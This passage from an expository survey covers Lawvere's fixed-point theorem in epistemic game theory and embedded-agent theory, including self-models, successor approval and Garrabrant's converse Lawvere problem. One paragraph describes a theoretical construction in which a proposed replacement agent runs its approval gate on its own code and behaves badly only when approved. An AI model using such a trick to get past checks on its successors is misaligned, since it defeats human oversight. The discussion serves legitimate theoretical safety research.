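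One can build the final coalgebra in stages. Suppose that each player has two strategies and P contains all finite sets. At first, each player has a single type that expresses no belief. At the next stage, a type is a set of the other player's strategies, so there are four types. Combining two strategies with four types gives eight states, so the following stage has 2⁸ = 256 types, and the one after that has 2⁵¹². Each stage adds one more level of beliefs about beliefs. The construction reaches the final coalgebra when a further stage changes nothing, which takes infinitely many stages. This example includes the empty set, so one type considers nothing possible, which Brandenburger and Keisler's definition does not allow.

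Abramsky and Zvesper apply the method in three categories.

For sets, P(U) contains the subsets of U with fewer than κ members, where κ is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size that cannot be reached from smaller sizes by taking powersets or unions. A set with fewer than κ members then also has fewer than κ subsets, which Abramsky and Zvesper need for the operator "believes". Even if P(U) contained only finite subsets, the construction would need a second infinite run of stages after the finite stages and their limit.

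These structures are complete only in a limited sense, because each player can assume every small set of the other's states but not the set of all of them. Suppose that the strategy sets are smaller than κ. If Bob also had fewer than κ states, P would contain every set of them, so Ann would have more types than Bob, though still fewer than κ. By the same reasoning, Bob would have more types than Ann, which is a contradiction. So Bob has at least κ states, and the set of all of them is not in P. No state of Ann therefore assumes the statement that is always true of Bob, which would mean having an entirely open mind about him. This is the first item on Brandenburger and Keisler's list of possible holes.

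**Stone spaces** are compact spaces in which any two points can be separated by dividing the space into two closed parts. The infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that Brandenburger and Keisler used as types are an example. P(U) contains the closed subsets of U, including U itself, so the previous difficulty does not arise. The construction stops changing after one infinite run of stages. Each closed set then corresponds to exactly one type, whereas Brandenburger and Keisler's map from types onto the sets to be assumed allowed several types to assume the same set.

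In this structure q defines a closed set, so its complement D is open. If D were also closed, some states of Bob would assume it, and those states would form a closed set. Some state of Ann would assume that set and would therefore believe that Bob assumes D, which is impossible. So D is not closed, which means that some states outside D have states in D arbitrarily close to them.

**Algebraic lattices** are ordered structures such as P(ℕ), the collection of all sets of natural numbers, and the permitted maps are the Scott-continuous ones. There are two suitable choices of P, one consisting of downward-closed sets and the other of upward-closed sets. The construction again needs only one infinite run. However, combining predicates can produce a set that is not closed in the required direction, and one then has to enlarge it until it is.

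Brandenburger and Keisler had noted that there was no general account of how complete structures relate to universal and terminal structures, which game theorists also use. Coalgebra partly answers this, because terminal structures are final coalgebras and, by Lambek's lemma, are complete for the sets in P. Game theorists had used similar constructions before. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet built a universal space of types for probabilistic beliefs, and Lawrence Moss and Ignacio Viglizzo later described it explicitly as a final coalgebra. Abramsky and Zvesper considered their treatment a sketch. They do not show that the predicates in P are rich enough to express rationality and yield the familiar solutions of games, which leaves Brandenburger and Keisler's other question unanswered. In the 2012 version, Abramsky and Zvesper also suggest that coalgebra could become a general theory of systems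 with reflexive behaviour, with possible uses in biology and economics.

### Changing the set theory or the logic

Abramsky and Zvesper avoid the paradox by restricting what the players can assume. Başkent's doctoral dissertation, *Some Non-Classical Methods in Epistemic Logic and Games* (2012), instead changes the theory in which the argument takes place. Başkent gives practical reasons for the change. If players can restart a game, a description of one of its states may have to mention that same state. A player who receives conflicting information in a dialogue without revising any beliefs ends up with inconsistent ones.

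The first change is to set theory. The axiom of foundation in standard set theory forbids circles of membership, and non-well-founded set theory replaces it with an axiom that allows them. Such circles can arise if we identify each state, as is natural, with the set of states the player considers possible in it. In the four-state example, a1 would be {b1} and b1 would be {a1}. Under the axiom usually chosen to replace foundation, the only solution is a set whose sole member is itself, so all four states would be that set. To keep them distinct, one has to build something else into the states, such as the players' strategies.

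Abramsky and Zvesper's analysis suggests that this change cannot remove the paradox by itself. The Basic Lemma uses two relations and regular logic, so it holds whatever the states are made of. Başkent does not expect the paradox to disappear either, since Russell's paradox also survives in non-well-founded set theory. The dissertation constructs counter-models to Brandenburger and Keisler's argument, but it also gives "believes" and "assumes" a non-standard semantics. Some such change is unavoidable, because as long as both words keep their original definitions and Ann considers something possible, she has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D.

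The second change is to a paraconsistent logic, and the reduction to Lawvere's theorem shows its effect more directly. The added truth value "both true and false" is a fixed point of negation, so q(x₀) can take that value. Başkent uses topological models. In the usual ones, each statement is true on a closed set and its negation is true on the closure of the complement, so both are true on the boundary. This negation is not natural in Abramsky and Zvesper's sense, because whether a negated statement is true at a point depends on the neighbouring points. Their lemma therefore does not cover it, and one has to construct the models directly.

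Başkent finds that the paradoxical sentence can be true in some of these models. The abstract of the later article, *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (2015), describes the paradox as "solved" in them. That is generous, because game theorists wanted assumption-complete structures, and a structure can make the sentence true without being assumption-complete.

Abramsky and Zvesper began by asking more broadly whether mathematical arguments about one person generally have versions for several interacting people. They answered this only for Lawvere's theorem. Başkent's Yablo-like version of the paradox provides another test. Each player in an infinite line has beliefs only about players further along, so no chain of beliefs returns to the player it started from. Composing the relations therefore never gives a table with the same states on both sides, and Abramsky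 and Zvesper's method has no diagonal to use. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) gives another Yablo-like version, in a logic that also includes time.

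## What the theorem says about an agent's model of itself

A game theorist describes Ann and Bob from outside the game, but an embedded agent has to describe a world that includes itself. Demski and Garrabrant give two arguments that it cannot do this completely. The first is about how much room the agent has, since "an agent can't fit inside its own head". The second is that paradoxes of self-reference make a fully accurate world-model in a certain sense impossible, and it depends on what the agent does with a prediction of its own action. Only the second argument is a case of Lawvere's theorem.

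### The size argument

A full model of the environment includes a full model of the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant infer that this self-model alone would have to be as big as the whole agent, which leaves no room for anything else. Suppose the world consists of three switches and the agent is two of them. The world has eight states and the agent only four, so the agent cannot be in a different state for each state of the world. If its two switches record their own positions, nothing is left to record the third. This argument only counts states, without using diagonalization, and it applies whatever the agent does.

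The argument assumes that the model has to store every detail separately. But a world with regularities may have a short description, and a self-printing program contains a full description of itself. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, writing that an agent much smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. Such an agent lacks computing power rather than storage. The argument also fails for infinite agents. The even numbers are only part of the natural numbers, yet they correspond one to one with all of them, and an infinite agent could similarly contain a copy of the world around it.

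The size argument has a version for time. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026), a paper in computability theory, considers a machine that has to stop within a fixed number of steps. If simulating one step always takes more than one step, the machine cannot simulate itself within its own limit. The paper calls this an instance of Lawvere's theorem, but it follows by arithmetic from the assumption about simulation time. We need the diagonal argument to rule out a shortcut that predicts the result without simulating every step. Suppose some method could predict the yes-or-no output of every machine with a limit of 1,000 steps, and needed only 900 steps to do so. A machine with that limit could then apply the method to its own text and output the opposite of the predicted answer in the remaining steps.

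Demski and Garrabrant think size matters because of how idealised agents learn. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a collection of hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that predict its observations well. Many guarantees about this process assume that the collection contains the true hypothesis. An agent that cannot store even one complete description of its world violates that assumption, and its probabilities may oscillate forever.

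Demski and Garrabrant contrast such an agent with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment but is not itself computable. The diagonal argument explains why an ideal predictor of this kind has to be uncomputable. Suppose a computable rule, of any size, predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far. The sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the rule's prediction is also computable, and the rule gets every digit of it wrong.

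### The contrary agent

Suppose an agent must choose 0 or 1. It hears a prediction v of its choice and then chooses 1 − v, so the prediction is always wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent like this and conclude that any predictor of its actions must either be inaccurate or withhold its prediction from the agent. The builders who set out to disprove the map of their road act like this agent.

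An agent with two actions can respond to a prediction in four ways, and only the contrary agent's way has no fixed point. An agent that does whatever it hears makes either prediction correct, so a predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to announce, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. The agent chooses how it responds to predictions, so it partly determines how much power a predictor has over it.

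*Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot*, a summary of a research project on self-modelling systems, extends this count to n actions. Of the nⁿ possible responses, (n − 1)ⁿ have no fixed point. The fraction is 1/4 for two actions and 8/27 for three, and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. The summary presents this fraction as the expected share of inputs on which no self-model can be right. But the figure depends on treating all responses as equally likely, and there is little reason to expect real agents to react at random to predictions of their own behaviour.

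So far the agent has received its prediction from someone else. Lawvere's table covers agents that make the predictions themselves. Let a, b and c be agents, and let E(x, y) be the action that x predicts for y. The numbers are those of the nine-cell table, with a row added for what the agents actually do:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a predicts | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| b predicts | 1 | **1** | 0 |
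| c predicts | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| they do | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent looks up its prediction about itself and takes the other action. Their actions therefore form the flipped diagonal, and none of the three agents predicts every action correctly. Agent b correctly predicts the actions of a and c but not its own.

In Lawvere's terms, X is the set of agents, V = {0, 1} is the set of actions, and g swaps the two actions. If the table were full, for every way the agents could behave, one of them would have predicted it. Since g has no fixed point, the table cannot be full. An observer outside the table can still predict all three agents correctly, and so can a fourth agent d that does not act against its prediction of itself. For example, d is right about everyone if it predicts 1, 0, 0 for the others and 1 for itself, and then does 1.

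In this example we assumed that the agents were contrary, but for computer programs we can show that a contrary agent exists. Vladimir Nesov interprets the halting problem this way in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Suppose a program P could take the text of any agent and always correctly output the agent's action, 0 or 1. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write an agent that runs P on the agent's own text and then does the opposite, so P is wrong about this agent. Nesov calls the agent's move "the diagonal step". It also works against a less capable predictor, as long as the agent knows how the predictor works and has enough computing power to simulate it.

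P could also be part of the agent, as its model of itself. The argument then shows that no agent of this kind has a method of self-prediction that would stay correct under every policy (rule for choosing actions) it could adopt, because one such policy is to consult the method and do the opposite of what it predicts.

### Self-models that the argument allows

The argument rules out a model that always gives an answer, is always right, answers only 0 or 1, covers every policy the agent could have, and is available to the agent before it acts. An agent could still know a good deal about itself.

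An agent can have a complete copy of its own source code. The contrary agent needs one because it has to run P on its own text. So if "model" means a description of the mechanism, an embedded agent that is a program can fully model itself. But no program can have a general method for deriving correct predictions from such descriptions.

A model that sometimes gives no answer can also be right whenever it does give one. The simplest method is to run the agent and see what it does. A contrary agent that applies this method to itself never gets a prediction and never acts, because each simulation starts another.

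Allowing probabilities can also make a correct prediction possible. If the agent is told that it will do 1 with probability p, and then does 1 with probability 1 − p, the prediction p = ½ is correct. A correct prediction is guaranteed to exist only if the agent's response varies continuously with p. An agent that does 1 whenever p is at most ½, and otherwise does 0, makes every prediction wrong.

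A two-valued prediction can be exactly right about a contrary agent that does not see it, for instance because the prediction is in a sealed envelope. Many other agents can read a correct prediction of their own action without making it false. An agent that always does 1 can predict this, read the prediction and still do 1. The argument applies only to methods that have to work for every policy, so it does not rule out an accurate model of the one policy an agent actually has.

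Competition gives agents a reason to be contrary. In *Diagonalization*, Habryka (2025) uses the word to mean simulating opponents to exploit them, and gives rock-paper-scissors as an example. If A predicts that B will play rock, A plays paper. If B correctly predicts that, B plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong. Likewise, if A predicts scissors, B plays paper, and if A predicts paper, B plays rock, so no prediction is a fixed point. Habryka concludes that the two players cannot both predict each other perfectly and act on their predictions.

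Habryka also describes the more competent agent as "containing" the smaller one, which reintroduces the size argument. A comment under the post objects that there is probably no useful ranking of agents by size. Agents can reason about each other's predictions without difficulty unless one of them acts against a prediction, and an agent can even act against its own prediction about itself. Lawvere's theorem supports the comment, because its proof involves no comparison of the agents' sizes, and in the table of a, b and c, each agent makes the same number of predictions.

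### Why an agent might avoid predicting itself

Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which self-knowledge leads to a bad decision. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe.

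Let Q be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose Q is provable. Then the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of Q is then true. So is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.
3. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true".
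4. Löb's theorem, a consequence of the diagonal lemma, states that a theory that proves this about Q also proves Q.

So Q is provable, and the agent takes the $5. The proof contains no error. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

Nesov proposed the diagonal step as a remedy for this kind of problem. Before deciding, the agent looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that it will *not* take the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $10. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no such proof exists within that length, because the agent would find it and take the $10, making the proved statement false.

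This also removes the misleading proofs. The agent can easily prove "if I take the $10, I get $10". If it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get $0", it could conclude that it will not take the $10. The combined proof is only slightly longer than the two together, so a high enough maximum rules out the misleading one. A commenter on the post pointed out that this may fail because the maximum is part of the agent's program, so raising it could lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed that this was possible.

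In this design the agent cannot prove in advance what it will do, but it can still prove what would follow from each action, which it needs in order to choose. The design uses the contrary agent to make decisions, whereas the halting problem uses it as a counterexample. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related probabilistic agent that takes a different action whenever it is too sure of what it is about to do. Such an agent eventually tries every action, but what it learns can be misleading, because an action taken rarely and unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken regularly. For example, someone hiring a security guard might overlook a single unpredictable theft but would not hire a person who steals regularly.

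Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that there is no good theory of what it means to consider an action one will not take. They say they are not worried about future machines inferring their own actions. People have no trouble taking the $10, and a practical machine could probably avoid the mistake too.

### Approving a successor

An agent that can rewrite its own program has to judge a future version of itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that departs from its default behaviour only when it can prove that doing so is at least as good. To approve a successor that works the same way, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, that theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

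Fallenstein and Soares discuss two ways around this. The first uses a series of ever stronger theories, each of which proves that the theorems of the one before are true. An agent using the seventh theory can approve a successor using the sixth, but after seven rewrites no weaker theory is left in the series. The second uses an infinite series that runs the other way, where each theory proves the next one reliable, though only for a restricted class of statements. This permits any number of rewrites. These results depend on facts about provability that Lawvere's theorem does not supply, and they limit what an agent can prove about its successor's *reasoning*, while the contrary agent limits predictions of *actions*.

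*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) is closer to the contrary agent. It considers an automatic gate, such as a test suite, that receives the current agent and a proposed replacement and must always return a decision. The paper uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct replacements that defeat the gate. For example, a replacement could run the gate on its own text, then behave badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Only wrongly approving a replacement does harm, and a gate can avoid that error by rejecting everything it cannot verify, though it will then turn down some good replacements.

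### Where Lawvere's name appears

AI safety researchers rarely mention Lawvere when they discuss this limit. Nesov starts from the halting problem, Fallenstein and Soares work with Gödel's and Löb's theorems, and Demski and Garrabrant introduce self-reference through the liar paradox. LessWrong's index page on embedded agency lists more than a hundred posts, the latest from April 2026, and none has Lawvere's name in its title. Titles are weak evidence of a post's contents, but these suggest that his theorem is not a standard reference for the topic.

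A commenter on Habryka's post explicitly connects Lawvere's theorem to agents, explaining that the trick is to construct a map without fixed points. Agents can enact such a map through their behaviour, by turning beliefs or observations into actions. *Representational Incompleteness*, an essay on a personal website, also cites Lawvere for a limit on self-models, but it misstates the theorem by omitting the requirement of a full table. In its version, any map from an object to itself has a fixed point if the object has a point. The flip on {0, 1} is a counterexample, since it swaps the two elements and fixes neither.

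Researchers in this field who name Lawvere are often interested in what can be represented. *Fixed Points*, a series that Garrabrant posted on the AI Alignment Forum in 2018, has about thirty exercises, a discussion and four research posts. Two of the research posts have Lawvere's name in the title. One of them, Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), begins with the diagonal argument against a universal total computable function and then looks for a way around it.

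The discussion sorts fixed-point theorems into three groups, named after L. E. J. Brouwer, Lawvere and Stefan Banach. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point without showing where it is. Banach's theorem finds one by applying a function repeatedly, just as repeatedly halving a number brings it closer to 0. In Lawvere's group, one constructs the fixed point by applying a function to its own code. The discussion traces the difficulty with approving successors to this group. It also places here the self-printing programs that explain why it makes sense for an agent to reason about itself.

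The exercises on diagonalisation go from Cantor's theorem to Lawvere's theorem for sets, first in its contrapositive form and then as a way to construct the fixed point. Later exercises replace arbitrary functions with computable ones to derive the undecidability of the halting problem, and with substitutions into formulas to derive the diagonal lemma.

Another exercise uses a rotation of the circle, which has no fixed point, to show that no space X has a continuous surjection onto the space of continuous functions from X to the circle. The same proof doesn't work for the interval from 0 to 1, because every continuous map from the interval to itself has a fixed point.

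## Garrabrant's question about a space of agents

A contrary agent with two actions always takes the one that wasn't predicted, so every prediction is wrong. But if it takes each action with probability ½, a prediction of ½ can be right. In March 2017, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agents that act with probabilities can form a complete collection, meaning that for every way of responding to the agents in the collection, one of them responds that way.

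The post, republished as *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2018), starts with an agent that makes an observation and then takes either action A or action B. The agent can randomise, so its policy is a function that maps each possible observation to the probability, in [0, 1], that it takes A. Suppose it observes only one other agent. If X is the collection of agents, a policy is a function X → [0, 1], and the table entry E(x, y) is the probability that x takes A on observing y.

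Garrabrant wants a small change in the observed agent to change the response only slightly, so policies have to be continuous. A small change in an agent should also change its policy only slightly. Otherwise an agent could not base its response on what the other agent's policy is, because that response might jump when the other agent changed a little. Finally, the collection should be rich enough that every continuous policy belongs to some agent. This gives the question:

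*Is there a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X onto the space of continuous functions X → [0, 1]?*

A topological space is a set with enough structure to define continuity, given by choosing which subsets count as open. The space of functions in the question does not exist in a suitable form for every X, but Garrabrant also gives a version without it. In that version, the goal is to find a continuous table E: X × X → [0, 1] in which every continuous function X → [0, 1] is a row.

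For example, let the agents be the numbers from 0 to 1 and let E(x, y) = xy. The table is continuous, but its rows are only the straight lines through the origin with slopes from 0 to 1. No agent has the policy "always take A" or the policy 1 − y. We could add agents with these policies, but that would add more agents to observe, and so more policies to cover.

### What the diagonal argument excludes

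Garrabrant notes that many people at first expect a negative answer, because of counting or diagonalisation. Counting does not rule out a positive answer, because there are exactly as many continuous functions from [0, 1] to itself as there are numbers in [0, 1]. Some table indexed by those numbers therefore contains all the functions, and the difficulty is to make the table continuous.

The usual diagonal argument also fails. If a full table exists, some agent a has the policy of taking A with probability 1 − E(y, y) on observing y. When a observes itself, E(a, a) = 1 − E(a, a), so it takes A with probability ½, which is not a contradiction. Replacing p ↦ 1 − p with another continuous map from [0, 1] to itself doesn't give a contradiction either, because every such map has a fixed point.

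If the agents chose compass directions instead of probabilities, V would be a circle. A quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point, so a full table would be impossible. Garrabrant suggests using this case to test proposed solutions, because a construction that would work equally well for the circle must contain a mistake.

The diagonal argument still restricts X. In a full table, every continuous function h: X → [0, 1] is the row of some agent a, so h(a) = E(a, a). Each h therefore agrees with the diagonal d(x) = E(x, x) at some point, even if h is not of the form g(d(x)).

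This means the agents cannot form a space of infinite sequences of symbols in which sequences are close if they agree for a long time at the start. Since d is continuous, reading enough of a sequence x always establishes either that d(x) is below ⅔ or that it is above ⅓. Suppose we stop reading as soon as we have established at least one of these. Let h(x) = 1 if we have established that d(x) is below ⅔, and otherwise let h(x) = 0. Each value of h depends on only finitely many symbols, so h is continuous. But h never agrees with d, because h(x) is 1 only where d(x) < ⅔ and 0 only where d(x) > ⅓.

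The construction of h splits X into two separate open parts, which is impossible if X is connected. When X is connected, the diagonal argument gives no contradiction, because every continuous h agrees with d somewhere. The constant policies are rows of the table, so d takes every value from 0 to 1. For any continuous h, d − h is at least 0 where d is 1 and at most 0 where d is 0, so it is 0 somewhere because X is connected.

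A full table may not exist even when Lawvere's theorem does not rule it out. For example, let V be {0, 1} with 0 below 1, and permit only monotone functions. Every permitted function V → V has a fixed point, but Todd Trimble proves in *Cantor's theorem for posets* that no partially ordered set X has a monotone surjection onto the monotone functions X → V. For finite X, this follows from counting. Each element x gives a different monotone function, which is 1 at x and everything above it, and 0 elsewhere. The constant function 0 is not among these, so there are more functions than elements.

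### Joining Brouwer's theorem to Lawvere's

Garrabrant also had a mathematical motive. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a closed ball of any finite dimension to itself has a fixed point. If a full table of continuous functions into [0, 1] existed, Lawvere's theorem would imply the one-dimensional case, where the ball is an interval, with E(a, a) as the fixed point. Qiaochu Yuan, who pointed out this connection to Garrabrant, had asked the same question three years earlier.

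Garrabrant saw this as a way to unify two groups of results that keep appearing in decision theory. Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on the kind of self-application that Lawvere described. Brouwer's theorem and its relatives imply that games have Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. One proof constructs a continuous map that shifts each player's probabilities towards more profitable actions. At a fixed point, no profitable shift remains, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

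A positive answer would only partly connect the two groups. The one-dimensional case already has a short proof, and even a game with two players and two actions each involves two probabilities, so its strategies form a square. A proof that X exists might also use Brouwer's theorem, which would make the derivation circular. *The Countable Reals* (2024) does derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's in every finite dimension, but inside a special topos. Higuchi distinguishes such approaches from Michael Shulman's proof of Brouwer's theorem, which relies on a type theory with additional structure for continuity and not on Lawvere's theorem alone.

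### No continuous choice of agents

Garrabrant first asked for a homeomorphism (a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions) between X and the space of policies. Sam Eisenstat showed that none exists. If one did, the agent with a given policy would depend continuously on that policy. Lawvere's proof would then give a way to choose a fixed point for every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself so that the fixed point varies continuously with the function, which is impossible.

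Eisenstat's argument works even if several agents share a policy. So if Garrabrant's space exists, every method of finding an agent with a given policy is discontinuous.

This also limits a strategy that a commenter called Marcello proposed under *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, which is to look for a space X with a continuous surjection onto the continuous functions X → X and with [0, 1] as a retract. The retract condition means there are continuous maps s: [0, 1] → X and r: X → [0, 1] with r(s(v)) = v for every v. Given a policy q: X → [0, 1], the function s ∘ q goes from X to X, so it is the row of some x. Applying r to that row recovers q, so every policy has an agent.

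P(ℕ), the collection of all sets of natural numbers, has a full table of functions to itself, but [0, 1] is not a retract of it. The only open subset of P(ℕ) that contains the empty set is P(ℕ) itself. If r: P(ℕ) → [0, 1] is continuous, then for any positive distance, the sets B with r(B) within that distance of r(∅) form an open collection containing ∅. This collection is therefore all of P(ℕ), so r is constant. [0, 1] is also not a retract of any other space X with a full table of functions to itself if the indices can be chosen continuously. Such a choice would give a continuous choice of fixed points for X. If there were continuous maps s: [0, 1] → X and r: X → [0, 1] with r ∘ s the identity, then for any continuous g: [0, 1] → [0, 1], a fixed point x of s ∘ g ∘ r would give a fixed point r(x) of g. This would provide a continuous choice of fixed points for [0, 1], which Eisenstat's argument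 rules out.

Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela had already studied a more general question, whether a retraction from a larger self-representing structure can explain why fixed points exist. Higuchi reports that they obtained a result for certain ordered sets. A commenter on Garrabrant's post says that Soto-Andrade and Varela mentioned the case of [0, 1] as an unsolved problem.

### Policies that need more precision than the table has

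David Simmons found an obstacle that doesn't involve self-reference. It uses uniform continuity. A function is uniformly continuous if, for any desired accuracy in the output, one degree of accuracy in the input is enough everywhere. If a table is uniformly continuous, the same input accuracy is enough for all its rows, so any policy that needs greater input accuracy cannot be one of them.

Suppose, for instance, that the agents are the numbers from 0 to 1, and that between any two observed agents, a row changes by no more than the distance between them. Between y = 0 and y = 0.01, a row can change by at most 0.01, but √y rises from 0 to 0.1, so it is not a row. A table with steeper rows would contain √y, but some even steeper function would still be missing.

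Alex Mennen collected Simmons's results and proofs in the comments. A metric space has a defined distance between any two points. A Polish space has a topology that can be defined by a complete metric, and it contains a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. A space is locally compact if each point has a compact neighbourhood.

- No metric space X has a uniformly continuous table whose rows include every uniformly continuous function X → [0, 1].
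- The same is true if "uniformly continuous" is replaced in both places by "uniformly continuous on bounded sets".
- No locally compact Polish space X has a continuous table whose rows include every continuous function X → [0, 1].

The proof of the first theorem has two cases. If all distinct points are at least some fixed distance apart, every function is uniformly continuous and Cantor's theorem applies. Otherwise, Simmons takes pairs of points closer and closer together and builds a function that changes more across infinitely many of these pairs than any row can. The second theorem uses the same construction inside a bounded set. For the third, he chooses a metric in which continuity is equivalent to uniform continuity on bounded sets.

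In Simmons's interpretation, an agent has limited resources for distinguishing its inputs, which limit the policies it can implement. He then asked whether a table could at least contain all the policies with a fixed precision. It can in some spaces, but the table itself needs far more precision. Suppose agents are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and consider only policies that read the first n digits of the observed agent and return 0 or 1. Those n digits can take 2ⁿ values, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) policies, and identifying an agent's policy takes at least 2ⁿ of that agent's digits. For n = 20, that is more than a million digits. Simmons concluded that such a table would not be feasible to implement.

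A related argument excludes every space that is a union of countably many compact sets and in which each point in the closure of a set is the limit of a sequence in that set. These spaces include every locally compact Polish space and the rational numbers, which are not locally compact.

1. Take a sequence of agents that converges to another agent. On these agents alone, a continuous policy is a convergent sequence of probabilities.
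2. Each compact set of agents supplies a compact set of such sequences, and all the sequences in a compact set converge at least as fast as some common rate.
3. Arbitrarily close to any of these sequences there is one that converges too slowly to belong to the set. By a theorem of René-Louis Baire, countably many sets as thin as this cannot include every convergent sequence.
4. Any convergent sequence of probabilities extends to a continuous policy on the whole of X, so some continuous policy has no agent.

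Mennen pointed out that Simmons's third theorem does not cover all Polish spaces. For example, it leaves out infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which is not a countable union of compact sets either. But the diagonal argument for sequences covers the remaining spaces if we apply it to only some of the agents. By a theorem of Witold Hurewicz, a Polish space X that is not a countable union of compact sets contains a closed copy Z of the space of infinite sequences of natural numbers. The space of sequences also maps continuously onto X. Given a full table for X, we could therefore label the rows with sequences and keep only the columns in Z. Every continuous function Z → [0, 1] extends to X, so the smaller table would be full too, and the earlier argument shows that no such table exists.

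So no Polish space answers Garrabrant's question. As Mennen had explained, a standard theory of computation with points and continuous functions is set in Polish spaces, so this rules out a solution that is computable in that sense. The remaining candidates are larger or less regular spaces.

### McCallum's preprint

In May 2020, Rupert McCallum announced in *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* that the answer is negative for all spaces. The accompanying preprint, McCallum (2020), states that if the space of policies exists for a space X, there is no continuous surjection from X onto it. The preprint also states a positive result for a weaker version of the problem. The latest version of the preprint dates from the same month.

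The negative result relies on Lawvere's proof being constructive. McCallum therefore argues that the surjection would have to encode everything non-constructive about Brouwer's theorem. The proof of the negative result uses a restricted universe of sets in which, according to McCallum, the surjection would provide a fixed point that does not exist.

For the interval, this last step looks wrong. The restricted universe contains everything computable from its members, so every continuous g: [0, 1] → [0, 1] in it has a fixed point there. If some rational number is a fixed point, it belongs to the universe. If none is, then at every rational v a computation eventually shows whether g(v) is above or below v, and repeatedly halving the interval leads to a fixed point. This does not extend to two dimensions, where some computable maps of the square to itself have no computable fixed point. But Garrabrant's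 question concerns the interval, so the proof as it stands does not settle it.

The positive result gives the same set two topologies. A′, the set with the finer topology, indexes the rows of the table, and A″, the set with the coarser one, indexes the columns. Without further conditions, a continuous surjection from A′ onto the continuous functions A″ → [0, 1] is easy to find. If A″ is the interval, it has as many points as there are such functions, and making every subset of A′ open makes every function on A′ continuous. But Lawvere's proof also requires the altered diagonal to be continuous on A″, since only continuous functions on A″ are rows. McCallum therefore needs an additional condition, which Higuchi calls descent.

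In the forum discussion, McCallum used sequences of 0s and 1s whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. In the coarser topology, finitely many positions in the sequence determine any continuous function to [0, 1] to within a given accuracy. If the diagonal d were continuous on A″, finitely many positions would be enough to show either that d(x) is below ⅔ or that it is above ⅓. The function h from the earlier argument would then be continuous but not a row, so these spaces cannot have both the surjection and the continuous diagonal. The final section of McCallum's preprint refers to the same two topologies, so its positive result has the same problem.

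Another suggestion in that section is to limit the complexity of policies. The agents could then cover all policies computable in polynomial time, but the table itself would not be computable in polynomial time. The table would be more complex than its rows, as in the halting problem.

Higuchi's October 2026 survey includes McCallum's negative result but not its proof. Since the proof has a gap and no full table is known, Garrabrant's question is best regarded as still open for non-Polish spaces.

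### An agent that treats others as they treat it

In October 2017, Garrabrant posed a stronger problem in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*. A continuous map f: X → Y is ubiquitous if every continuous map X → Y agrees with it at some point. The stronger problem asks for a ubiquitous map f from X to its space of policies. Such a map is surjective, since it must agree somewhere with each constant map. The problem is motivated by the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the open-source version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. Let E(x, y) be the probability that x cooperates with y, so that f sends x to the policy y ↦ E(x, y). If f is surjective, then for any agent b there is an agent a that treats every y as y treats b. A fair agent treats every y as y treats it, which requires a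 = b. Ubiquity guarantees that such an agent exists, because the map that takes b to the policy y ↦ E(y, b) is continuous and must agree with f at some a. Then E(a, y) = E(y, a) for every y. By the same argument, there is an unfair agent u with E(u, y) = 1 − E(y, u) for every y. When a and u meet, their probabilities of cooperating must be equal and add up to 1, so each is ½.

### Is continuity the right requirement?

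A commenter on Garrabrant's post objected that continuous agents cannot play matching pennies perfectly. In this game, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match. If Ann knows that Bob will show heads with probability p, her best response is heads when p is above ½ and tails when p is below ½. To play perfectly, her probability of showing heads must jump from 0 to 1 at p = ½, which is impossible for a continuous policy.

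Ann can still come as close to perfect play as she likes. If her probability of heads rises linearly from 0 at p = 0.49 to 1 at p = 0.51, her chance of winning is at most 0.0025 lower than with perfect play, because her choice hardly matters near p = ½. Allowing perfect play would bring back the diagonal argument. Bob's best response to Ann jumps in the opposite direction, from 1 to 0 at ½, and as an operation on [0, 1] this jump has no fixed point if its value at ½ is also 0 or 1. If such operations were permitted, no full table could exist. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that Garrabrant's space would contain every agent of interest, but the question needs some restriction that excludes such jumps.

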